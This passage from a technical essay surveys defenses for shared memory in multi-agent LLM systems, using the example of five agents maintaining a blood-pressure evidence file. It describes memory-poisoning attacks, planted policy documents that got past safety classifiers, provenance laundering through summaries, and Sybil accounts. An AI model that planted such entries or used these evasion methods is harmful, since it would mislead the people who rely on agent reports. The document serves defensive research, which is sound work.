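| Withhold everything derived from outside material | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Limit each claim's use according to its source | 2.6% | 86.3% |

Withholding everything did so badly because most of what users asked the agent to remember came alongside a web page, an email or another outside document.

The rule in the last row is SAFE-Mem's own. It gives each claim a kind, which describes what the claim would do if an agent acted on it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. A claim's authority is the strongest kind that its source can establish, and the claim counts only as the lower of the two:

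level = min(kind, authority)

Suppose a web page states that the team has agreed to ignore trials with fewer than 500 patients. An agent that saved this as a rule would throw out B's trial of 400. Under SAFE-Mem, a web page can only establish descriptions, so an agent can use the claim to answer a question about what the page says but not one about the team's rules. Repeating the claim on more pages doesn't raise its authority. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks against a defense based on consensus succeeded 36.0% of the time with three reworded copies of each attack and 68.1% with five. The success rate against SAFE-Mem stayed between 5.6% and 7.5%.

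The strict rule in the table is Li, Kang and colleagues' version of a design from Louck's *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026). Louck reports much better results for the original design, which blocked every attack he tried and no legitimate actions. It avoided blocking legitimate actions by letting outside information lead to an action, such as a payment, if two independent trusted sources confirmed it or the user approved. Without this exception, the design still blocked every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

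Louck's tests counted only harmful actions, while those by Li, Kang and colleagues also counted misleading answers. When they read Louck's rule more loosely, so that it restricted only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. For the blood-pressure file, answers matter more than actions because the doctor relies on what the agents report.

Neither design can check whether a trial report is true. An agent can falsely claim that the drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points without using anyone else's authority.

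### Five permissions

Control over any one of five permissions could be enough to keep B's trial from the doctor.

| Permission | How it could keep B's trial from the doctor |
|---|---|
| Read | Hide the trial from the agent that answers the doctor |
| Add | Bury the trial under other entries |
| Overwrite | Replace the trial with a different text |
| Delete | Remove the trial |
| Promote | Leave the trial as a candidate forever |

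According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, most current systems either share all memory or give each agent a separate one. Separate memories are safe, but they keep useful information from being shared. In a test on patient records, Li, Kang and colleagues found that giving each user a separate memory prevented a malicious user's entries from causing any wrong lookups, but it also removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. SAFE-Mem also prevented the wrong lookups but removed only 2.0%.

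A common compromise is to assign permissions by role. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) defines three roles. Viewers can read and query a workspace, stewards can also edit it, and owners have full control. A colleague who loads the workspace gets a separate draft, so their edits don't affect the published version. But these roles alone wouldn't stop A from editing out B's trial if both were stewards.

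### Permissions that change over time

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a store for teams whose permissions change while they work. The system keeps one record of which users may use which agents, and another of which agents may use which resources, such as databases. Each entry lists the agents that helped to write it and the resources they used. When user u puts a question to agent a at time t, the agent can retrieve entry m only if

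agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

A user can find an entry only if the user currently has access to every agent that contributed to it and the answering agent has access to every resource the entry is based on. If someone loses access to a database, old entries based on it disappear from that person's searches.

In one test, five users asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61%, and accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, accuracy rose as the researchers gradually granted permissions and fell as they took them away, and users reached only what their current permissions allowed. These tests were about privacy and efficiency, and neither included a writer that was mistaken or hostile.

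A privacy rule can also hide a correction. If B found its trial in a subscription database that the answering agent can't use, the doctor would see A's conclusion with no sign of the contrary evidence. The operator could show a notice that the search left something out, although even that would reveal a little about the hidden entry.

Rezazadeh and colleagues use a language model to redact entries before storing them, but they warn that language models can occasionally breach a policy. *AIM* (2026) instead applies read permissions in the search index, so a search can't return another user's private entry, regardless of a model's output.

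### A live test of MemClaw

MemClaw, the commercial service with the near-duplicate filter, controls both reading and writing by giving each agent a trust level from 0 to 3. An agent at level 0 can only read. At level 1 it can also write within its own group, at level 2 it can also read other groups' entries, and at level 3 it can also write to other groups. The levels are configured rather than earned over time.

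Margalit and colleagues tested the service for four kinds of failure:

- Leakage: an agent reads something it has no permission to see.
- Stale propagation: agents keep using a value after another agent has changed it.
- Persistent contradictions: conflicting entries remain, and readers can't tell which is current.
- Lost provenance: nobody can trace an entry to its writer.

The leakage test found a serious gap that let an agent at level 1 fetch another group's entry by its identifier. The software checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 attempts in a repeat test failed. Even a good permission rule works only if the software applies it to every way of reaching an entry.

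New entries reached other agents in the same group in 117 of 120 checks, typically within a second. The service traced all 50 test chains of four linked entries back to the right writers. In all 90 cases where it accepted two contradictory entries, it marked the older one as outdated. However, its near-duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries in that test, so it resolved only 49% of the contradictions. Repetitive test data caused some of the rejections.

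Margalit's team built MemClaw, so they were testing their own service. They published the logs and the unflattering results, but they used only one customer account and didn't compare MemClaw with any other system.

MemClaw's rule for replacing old entries also favors whoever writes last. If B records that the drug lowered blood pressure by 2 points in a trial, and A later records 8 for the same trial, MemClaw would mark B's figure as outdated, even if B was right. The rule suits facts that change, such as a customer's address, but the result of a trial doesn't change, so a newer entry about it isn't necessarily more accurate.

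### Promotion by review

A store can also leave this decision to a reviewer. Diego Cuadros and colleagues, in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that every store selects which entries last, even if nobody designed the selection. They compare four methods:

| Who or what decides | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every entry stays | Easy | Plausible errors stay too |
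| Software applying principles that people wrote | Handles many entries | Misses whatever the principles leave out |
| Software applying tests or scores | Works well for measurable qualities | Entries can score well without being good |
| A person or committee | Can judge quality and evidence | Slow, and depends on the reviewer's knowledge and biases |

They suggest full review only for the lasting record that all agents rely on. Private notes, archived documents and notes on current work could have lighter rules. In the blood-pressure file, A could keep most of its 60 entries as private notes and submit only its main conclusions for review.

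The evidence comes from the records of one working system. Before it had a review process, three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until someone audited it. Later, under review, a reviewer rejected a defective version of a register and accepted a revised one. Review didn't stop an agent from inventing an analysis of a source it hadn't read, but the operator responded with a rule telling agents to abstain rather than make something up. The lasting record held only 12 event records and eight principles, all eight of which were approved by one operator. Cuadros and colleagues present these cases only as illustrations.

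### Rules that make capture harder

In an append-only store, agents can add entries but can't change or delete them. B's trial is then guaranteed to stay in the file, though it may go unseen. Cuadros and colleagues favor a similar rule, under which agents use the corrected entry but the old version stays in the history.

Some material still has to be deleted, such as a patient's name or an attacker's hidden instructions. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, and *ClawMMU* has to handle backups that restore old data. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long scenarios in which several people share a memory, found that systems struggled to be useful, respect permissions and forget on request at the same time.

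Quotas limit how much anyone can add. MemClaw accepts up to ten entries a second from each customer, but all of that customer's agents share the allowance. If one agent used it up, the service would reject the others' entries. To prevent one agent from dominating, a quota has to apply to each agent separately.

Suppose the blood-pressure file accepted at most 20 entries a week from each agent. A's share of the entries would fall from 60% to a third. If all entries matched a question equally well, as in the earlier example, the share of five-result searches returning only A's entries would fall from 7% to 0.3%. But B's trial would appear in only 8% of searches, up from 5%, and the team would lose 40 of A's entries.

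Linking rival entries would help B much more. If B marks its trial as disputing A's conclusion, the software can return both whenever a search finds either one. SAFE-Mem has a weaker version of this rule. It looks for contradictions among the claims a search has already found, and if one side has more authority, it marks only the other as contested. If A ranked higher than B, only B's trial would carry a warning.

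Another useful rule is that nobody approves their own work. Accountants have long followed it, and David Clark and David Wilson built it into a security model for commercial computer systems in 1987. In a shared store, it means that agent A can't promote its own entries. The rule works less well if the approver runs on the same model as A or has read only A's entries. It also doesn't stop A from rejecting another agent's entries.

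### A policy for the five agents

The team could combine these rules as follows:

1. **Read:** All five agents can read every submitted entry, including unreviewed and rejected ones, which carry a label.
2. **Add:** Each agent can submit 20 entries a week to the shared record and keep as many private notes as it likes.
3. **Overwrite:** An agent can replace only its own entries, and the old versions stay in the history. To challenge another agent's entry, it adds a rival, and searches return the two together.
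4. **Delete:** Only a human operator can delete an entry, and the history records the reason.
5. **Promote:** The software picks one of the other four agents at random to review each entry. The reviewer has to open the cited source before deciding, and the writer can appeal to the operator.

The policy depends on knowing who wrote each entry, which the signed records that Torra and Bras-Amorós recommend can help to establish.

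If an attacker takes over C and submits 1,000 false entries, the store accepts only the 20 that the quota allows and labels them unreviewed. The quota also protects the reviewers' time. In an ordinary week, B writes 10 entries and reviews 12 or 13. Without the quota, it would have to review 22 or 23, 15 of them by A. A could get around the quota by packing several findings into each entry, so the operator should also limit the length of entries.

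Suppose agent A counts one trial twice and submits six entries based on the mistake. If a different reviewer checks each entry, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing the mistake, at least one will almost certainly notice it (1 − 0.4⁶ ≈ 99.6%). But the chance that they reject all six is only 0.6⁶, or about 5%. They would probably approve some entries and reject others, even though all six rest on the same error. A rejection should therefore send any other entries that cite the same source back for review.

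The policy does worse against a well-made false report on the web, because the reviewer opens the source, finds that it supports the entry, and promotes the entry.

An agent gains little by writing first. If agent A submits its figure for a trial at 9:00 and agent B submits a different one at 11:00, B's figure becomes a rival to A's, even if a reviewer has already promoted A's, and no filter rejects it for being too similar. A can't win by writing last either, because it can't overwrite B's entry. A keeps a small advantage, since an agent that read the file at 10:00 saw only A's figure and may never look again. The store still needs a version check for pages that several agents edit together.

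### The limits of permissions

Permissions mainly restrict writers who shouldn't be writing, but the most capable writer is usually authorized. It can follow every rule in the policy and still fill its quota with persuasive entries based on one mistake, and only a reviewer who knows enough to disagree can stop it.

Such a reviewer will also reject good work. In the earlier example, A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time and B 80%, with independent errors. If B reviewed 60 of A's answers and rejected every one it disagreed with, it would reject, on average, 2.4 of the three wrong answers and 11.4 of the 57 right ones. The accuracy of the remaining answers would rise from 95% to almost 99%, but a fifth of A's correct answers would be lost.

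Keeping rejected entries readable, as the policy does, reduces this loss, but readers sometimes ignore labels. When a request needed more authority than a claim had, Li, Kang and colleagues tried labeling the claim as only a description instead of withholding it. The attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.2% with GPT-5.6-terra, and from 6.2% to 19.6% with GPT-4o-mini.

Review also takes time. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the team's original 100 entries would need almost 17 hours a week. A delay of a few days may not matter for a general question about a drug, but it could matter for a warning about a dangerous side effect.

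A group can also take control of the store through its approvers, as one did through the administrators of the Croatian Wikipedia. Under the policy, there is a one in four chance that A reviews B's trial. Requiring two reviewers to approve each entry would make it harder for a false one to get in, but either reviewer could then block an entry, and the chance that A is one of them would rise to one in two. Blocking an entry only when both reviewers reject it would protect B's trial better but let in more errors. When the reviewers disagree, the store could instead accept the entry and mark it as disputed.

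The operator who hears appeals has more power than any of the agents. Cuadros and colleagues warn that an operator may be biased or unable to judge the subject, and they consider how several approvers should share the job an unsolved problem. SAFE-Mem has a related weakness, because if an assistant persuades a user to endorse a claim, the claim gains the user's authority. An operator who knows little about blood pressure might start asking A which entries to approve, and A would then control promotion even though it has no permission to promote anything.

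## Does recording who wrote what protect the store?

The software must identify each entry's writer to enforce the quotas in the five agents' policy, and reviewers need to know which sources the writer used. A store keeps both facts in a provenance record.

### What a provenance record holds

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for provenance records. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a document or an entry. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is responsible for an activity, and can be a person, an organisation or a program.

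For B's entry on the negative trial, a record in these terms would contain:

- Entities: the journal article and B's entry
- Activity: the writing of the entry, on Tuesday from 10:00 to 10:04
- Agents: B, and the operator on whose behalf B acts
- Links: the activity used the article and produced the entry, so the entry derives from the article

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording the type of source, how the writer transformed it, the writer's confidence and any later changes. It also recommends keeping raw observations separate from extracted facts and inferences. For example, "The trial had 400 patients" is an extracted fact, while "the drug probably doesn't work" is an inference.

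A store needs records of who wrote each entry because software often can't judge an entry from its text. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plainly worded false statements to an agent's memory. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, even though the statements made up only 1.2% of the contents. A screening system that caught 83% of hidden instructions accepted all 360 false statements. *SMSR* (2026) proves that no fixed filter that looks only at an entry's content and the query is guaranteed to stop an attacker with unlimited attempts. This is a worst-case result, so such filters can still be useful.

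### Signatures and chained hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number. Changing one character gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. In a hash chain, each new hash also covers the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

where H is the hash function, eₙ is the nth entry with its provenance record, and ‖ means joining the two together.

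If someone changes entry 40 of 100, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash changes the 60 after it. But whoever runs the store could recompute all 61 in less than a second. The chain reveals tampering only if someone else has kept a copy of an earlier hash. If the doctor keeps h₁₀₀, the doctor can detect any later change to the 100 entries.

A digital signature ties an entry to a key. B signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If A alters B's entry or writes a new one in B's name without B's private key, the check fails. According to Socket's *altweb-context*, one small software package gives an agent stored text only if the signature is valid and the signer's key is on a local list. The list starts empty, so the package refuses all stored text at first.

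Neither method shows that an entry is true. If B misreads an 8 as a 2 and signs the result, the signature is still valid. A signature shows only that someone used the key. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that whoever controls a machine can change what ordinary software on it does, so an attacker who took over C's machine could probably sign as C. Two signatures may also come from one party, because A could create a second key almost instantly, and only whoever issues or approves the keys can prevent that.

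### How a forum comment becomes team policy

An entry can also lose its origin when agents summarize, even if no one tampers with it. Suppose C reads an anonymous comment on a web forum while looking for trials.

| Step | Text | Can the next reader see the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forum comment | "I'd probably ignore trials with fewer than 500 patients." | Yes |
| 2. C's note | "A forum commenter suggests ignoring trials with fewer than 500 patients." | Yes |
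| 3. Summary of C's notes | "Ignore trials with fewer than 500 patients." | **No: the origin disappears here** |
| 4. D retrieves the summary and writes a methods page | "We exclude trials with fewer than 500 patients." | No |
| 5. Summary of the methods page for all agents | "Team policy: exclude trials with fewer than 500 patients." | No |

B's trial of 400 patients now breaks a team policy that nobody on the team chose. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because C and D did write the entries under their names.

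*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes three changes that can give a claim too much weight: losing its attribution, gaining status and applying more broadly. In the example, step 3 removes the attribution, step 4 turns a suggestion into a practice, and step 5 extends it to every agent. Checking the wording at step 5 can't recover the attribution lost at step 3.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for summaries similar to *ClawMMU*'s low-water mark, so the forum comment's low status would carry through to step 5. Louck describes two other ways to disguise an origin. A trusted tool can repeat an outside claim, which then looks like the tool's own result. Several copies of a claim can also look like independent confirmation. In Louck's design, the software assigns each text an origin on arrival, based on the channel it came through and never on its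 content.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often summarizing causes this problem. They wrote 350 pairs of histories, mostly set in customer service. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it directly, and in the other it came from a source that couldn't authorize its later use, such as an outside report. They tested seven ways of writing memories, each with seven models.

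In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorized claim gained authority, and the remaining combination saved none of these claims. The problem is less uniform than this count suggests, because one case out of 350 was enough for a combination to be included. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorized claims gained authority, and another 8.2% went into memory with their status intact. So about two thirds of the unauthorized claims that were saved lost the limits on their use.

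When the researchers made the models save the claims, 55.8% of the claims gained authority. That fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement. In the forum example, that instruction would probably have kept the words "a forum commenter suggests" in the summary.

Commercial memory products can remove uncertainty too. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and LangMem a tentative remark that a colleague had become an administrator. Both stored it as a plain fact in all ten tests, while a store that kept the original wording never did.

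### Semantic Norm Drift

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied Semantic Norm Drift, their name for the effect of deliberately uploading a document that looks like company policy. In their experiment, three agents wrote reports from a shared vector database of 90 genuine documents. The researchers added one document, such as a supposed accounting rule, that led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers they were supposed to leave out. The database kept no record of where a document came from, so the agents treated the new one like any other policy.

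The researchers tested 70 such documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Five did not change the main model's behavior. The other 65 raised the share of outputs with a violation by 51 to 69 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For 59 of the 65, the main model's reasoning cited the planted document as its authority.

The abstract reports that four safety classifiers, programs that screen text for attacks and other harm, made no detections in 510 checks. The body of the paper gives 508 checks, and only two of the classifiers made no detections. The other two flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports. The researchers designed the documents to pass such filters, so the result shows that suitable wording can get past them, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

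The claim that investigators blamed the model for all 64 failures is true of only one of the three automatic methods Ahad and colleagues used to find the cause of a failure. Another method attributed 32 failures to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third gave an ambiguous answer every time. The methods come from a study of which agent causes a failure and at what step, so tracing a failure to a stored document was a new task for them.

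The paper also presents a proof that no audit of the model, including adversarial testing, could tell a poisoned store from a misaligned model. That conclusion seems too strong, because an auditor could run the same model without the suspect documents and check whether violations became rarer, as they did in the researchers' baseline runs.

The measured effect depends heavily on how one counts violations. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, but the figure rose to 87.7% when a language model also judged them. The five models tested were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, and one had also written many of the planted documents.

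Ahad and colleagues propose an information-flow control that needs two changes to the software. It labels every uploaded document as external in the database, and it removes any instructions about which data fields to include before an agent reads such a document. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. An older system kept its labels only during a session and lost them in 101 of the same 110 cases. But the software stores a summary of an external document as internal, so the new control would fail at step 3 of the forum example. An attacker could also reword the instructions to avoid removal.

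They also propose a counterfactual test for finding the entry responsible for a violation. The software removes one entry at a time, starting with those that searches return most often, and reruns the agents until the violation stops. This found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable scenarios and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The researchers ran the evaluation six times, changing the set-up between runs, and reported the last run. The detection rate across all 25 scenarios stayed between 76% and 84%, so the changes probably didn't affect it much. Like deleting one writer at a time, the test can miss a false policy that appears in two documents.

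### Do readers pay attention to source labels?

A provenance record can help only readers who take it into account. In a widely repeated result, Shub Argha of the software company Arcade.dev reports that a warning label reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The warning to agents was that another agent had written the context and that it might be out of date. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls this a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". Argha's result appears in the abstract of a conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*. The abstract doesn't define the contamination or give the models or the number of tests, so the result is weak evidence about any other store.

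*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) provides much better evidence. Six models each worked as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times. They read documents, saved notes and later handled requests such as paying an invoice. Some documents contained planted items, such as a false bank account number. The table shows how many of each model's 150 planted items later caused a wrong action.

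| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In the middle column, the model saw whether each note was trusted and which document it came from, but could ignore this information. In the last column, the software blocked any action based on an untrusted note until a simulated user approved it. That user wrongly approved one planted item in ten.

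Four of the six models hardly needed enforcement, but an operator can't be sure that the next version of a model will follow the labels as reliably. When a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted note and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The planted texts were simple, and Motwani didn't adapt them to get around the labels, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

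When nobody was attacking, enforcement also reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user. That share fell to 86% for every model, from between 89% and 100%. Each genuine fact from an outside document required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated the fact as the user's own statement. This is reasonable for an office assistant that relies on 15 outside facts. But nearly every fact in the blood-pressure file comes from outside, so the doctor might have to confirm most of the 100 entries.

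Kwon's results were less encouraging. Five older models read a false note saying that a colleague was an administrator, then decided whether to grant her access. Adding that the claim came from a user made almost no difference to four of them. Writing that she was "probably" an administrator cut wrong approvals from 81% of requests to between 0 and 40%. The models apparently responded more to how certain a note sounded than to who had written it. A second source worked better than any label. When three of the models could also check a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong decisions.

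Repetition can also mislead a model despite source labels. In a pilot with one small model, *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) added five contradictory summaries to the evidence for each question. Correct answers fell from 45 to 32 out of 64, even though every item had a source label. The model often changed its answer when only the order of the options changed, so the result may not apply to better models.

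### Ranking entries by their source

The software can use provenance to rank search results instead of relying on the reader to judge it. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis scores each entry with a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trust level of the channel it came through.

With the default weights, the ranking was statistically no better than having no defense. Trust could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175, but the false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity by closely matching the questions.

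Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust until an untrusted entry lost 0.245 points. Similarity could add at most 0.45, so an untrusted entry had to lead by more than half the similarity scale (0.245/0.45 ≈ 0.54) to outrank a trusted one. When most untrusted entries were harmless and the right answers came from trusted ones, the heavier weight raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. When the right answers came through an untrusted channel, the search returned none of the evidence for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to 4%.

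B's trial would be in the second position if the store treated outside documents as untrusted, much as it would be under Biba's strict reading rule. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many search results can come from each kind of source, without lowering any entry's score, but hasn't built this. For example, a search that returns five results might reserve two for outside evidence, and B's trial would compete only with other outside evidence for those two.

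### Tracing a wrong answer

When the doctor discovers that an answer was wrong, the operator needs to find the entries responsible. Provenance records show where an entry came from, but not whether the model used it. Citations don't reliably show this either. *Cited but Unused* (2026) examined claims that models had made from what they learned in training. Depending on the model, 33 to 84% of the answers stayed the same without the passage. Signals measured while the passage was in the prompt couldn't distinguish these claims from ones that depended on it. The operator therefore has to compare the model's answers with and without the passage, as the counterfactual test does.

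Other methods look for signs of an attack in the passages returned by a search. RAGForensics starts from an answer that someone has reported as wrong and asks a language model which passages support it. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RAGForensics on PoisonedRAG attacks. It detected between 85 and 99% of them, depending on the model and the questions. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, it found none of the planted policies, which read like legitimate documents.

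Chen and colleagues' own method, TRACE, doesn't need anyone to report an error first. It calculates how strongly each word in a passage pushes the model toward an answer, then checks whether the same influential words appear in several passages. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't usually provide for commercial models.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of harmless questions. On 17 questions where at least three honest passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE detects agreement among influential passages, which honest writers produce too. If A, C and D had each read a different trial showing that the drug works, TRACE could flag their entries.

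### Withdrawing an entry and everything derived from it

An operator who finds a false entry also has to deal with the material derived from it, which can include summaries, profiles, graphs and caches, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. At the end of Motwani's experiment, the software withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without source labels, the agents' notes didn't record which document they came from, so 67 to 93% of the planted items that the agents had saved stayed in memory, compared with none when the notes had labels.

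A complete withdrawal would have four steps:

1. Hide the false entry from searches, but keep it in the history.
2. Follow the derivation links to every entry based on it, directly or through other entries.
3. Rewrite each of those entries from its remaining sources, or withdraw it if it has none.
4. Notify every agent that has read any of them.

Suppose C's summary uses both A's mistaken claim about two trials and B's negative trial. Deleting the summary would remove the correct account of B's trial along with the mistake, while rewriting it would keep that account. The last step matters because agents may go on using what they have already read, as Khan's and Lyu's experiments showed.

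The main difficulty is deciding what counts as derived. The software can log everything an agent reads, but an agent usually reads more than it uses. Suppose C reads 20 entries in one session, including a false one, and then writes ten notes, only one of which relies on the false entry. Motwani's software tracks by session, so it would withdraw all ten. Motwani checked only that the planted items were gone and didn't count the legitimate notes removed along with them. Asking C to list the sources of each note would be more selective, but C might not list the false entry for the note that relied on it. A safer compromise would be to hold all ten for review.

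Withdrawal also depends on unbroken links. In the forum example, the operator could trace the comment to the team policy only if the software had linked every step. If the summary at step 3 had no link to C's note, withdrawing the comment and the note would leave the policy in place, and B's trial would stay excluded.

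## Can voting and reputation withstand a very capable writer?

A provenance record shows who wrote an entry, but not how far to trust that writer. When agents disagree about a claim, the store could let them vote on it or favor writers with a good track record. Both methods should give a capable writer like A more say than the other agents, because A is usually right. It is difficult to do this while still letting the others correct A when it is wrong.

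### How much should the best writer's vote count?

Suppose several agents vote on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the weights that give the group the best chance of answering correctly. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates their result. A voter who is right with probability p gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

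If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, each independent vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the writer is right. Taking the natural logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so each vote gets a weight: 2.20 for a writer that is right 90% of the time, 0.85 for one that is right 70% of the time, and zero for one that only guesses.

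Three of the weaker writers therefore outvote the stronger one by 2.54 to 2.20, but two don't, because their votes total only 1.69. When all three disagree with the stronger writer, they are right about 59% of the time.

For the blood-pressure file, suppose A is right 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, and each of the other four agents is right 80% of the time, like B. A's vote has a weight of 2.94, and each of the others has a weight of 1.39. A and any one other agent together outweigh the remaining three, so A is outvoted only when all four disagree with it. The group would be right 96.9% of the time, compared with 95% for A alone.

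This is a strong case for deferring to A, but it also means B can't win alone, however good its evidence. Votes record conclusions, so B's trial can affect the result only by changing other agents' minds before they vote.

The operator also has to know p, which requires a set of questions with known answers. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that each weight in the formula depends only on that voter's own competence. This is true only if the voters' errors are independent.

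### When several votes are worth one

If the three weaker writers are copies of one model and always make the same errors, two of their votes add no information. The three should then get a combined weight of 0.85, and the stronger writer should win.

Different models share many errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent voters would provide as much information as the panel:

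effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of voters and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, less than one such case would have been expected. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

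By the same formula, three writers with this correlation are worth about 1.7 votes. Their combined weight would be roughly 1.4 instead of 2.54, so they should no longer outvote the writer that is right 90% of the time.

Kohli's models are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

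A vote can't produce an answer that no voter gave, as Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no vote among them can be right more than 1 − β of the time. For 67 frontier models on open-ended mathematics, β was 5.2%, more than twice what a statistical model of the correlations between them predicted.

More capable voters won't necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The agents most able to correct A may be the most likely to share its mistakes. Chen found that the gains came from models that fail on different questions, so the blood-pressure team might do better to add a weaker agent of a different kind than another copy of A.

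### Many accounts, one writer

Unlike copies of a model, Sybil identities are accounts that one party runs but presents as independent. They can defeat any rule that gives each account a vote.

In 2002, John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that an open system can't stop one party from posing as many participants without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. Strangers on a network can test each other only by demanding something that uses resources, such as solving a puzzle. A party with ten times the resources can pass ten tests and appear as ten participants. To prevent this, all participants would have to take the test at the same time and have roughly equal resources, which isn't the case when one of them is a very capable writer.

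The operator of a private store can be that authority, but an open store has to make extra accounts hard to create or limit what they can do.

Identity checks make accounts more expensive, but often not by much. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, requires a verified phone number. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Gaming Consensus* that this costs an attacker about $3 a month per account. Stricter checks would cost attackers more but would also exclude some honest people.

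With a deposit, a writer puts up money and loses it if others refute the entry. This deters a false entry only if

chance of refutation × deposit > gain from the entry

With a deposit of $100 and a 20% chance of refutation, a false entry costs $20 on average. A company that expected to sell thousands of dollars' worth of a drug would pay that. A skilled writer is also less likely to be refuted, so it pays less per false entry than a clumsy one.

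Quotas limit the damage from each account, but an operator with ten accounts gets ten quotas. They therefore depend on identity checks.

### The Byzantine bound

Computer scientists have a well-known limit on how many dishonest members a group can tolerate. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group of n members can agree despite f faulty ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

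So fewer than one third of the members may be faulty. A faulty member can do anything, including telling different members different things. This kind of fault is called Byzantine, after a later paper by the same researchers about generals besieging a city.

A group of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose A tells B "yes", and C tells B that A said "no". B can't tell whether A gave two different answers or C is lying about what A said. A fourth agent could break the tie. Five agents can still tolerate only one faulty member, and tolerating two takes seven. Signed messages relax the limit if they arrive within a known time, but not if they can be delayed indefinitely.

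The bound guarantees only that the honest members end up with the same record, which may still be false. It also depends on a fixed limit on the number of faulty members, which is hard to justify when the members share a model. Suppose seven agents each have a 5% chance of misreading a trial. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more misread it is about 0.4%. If all seven make the same mistakes, the chance is 5%, and the whole group then agrees on the wrong reading.

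### WikiTrust

Reputation systems try to learn from experience which writers deserve trust. WikiTrust, Adler and de Alfaro's system for Wikipedia, does this by checking whether later editors keep a writer's changes. It scores an edit as

quality = [d(old, later) − d(new, later)] / d(old, new)

where d is the number of changes needed to turn one version into another, "old" and "new" are the versions before and after the edit, and "later" is a version that another editor saved afterwards.

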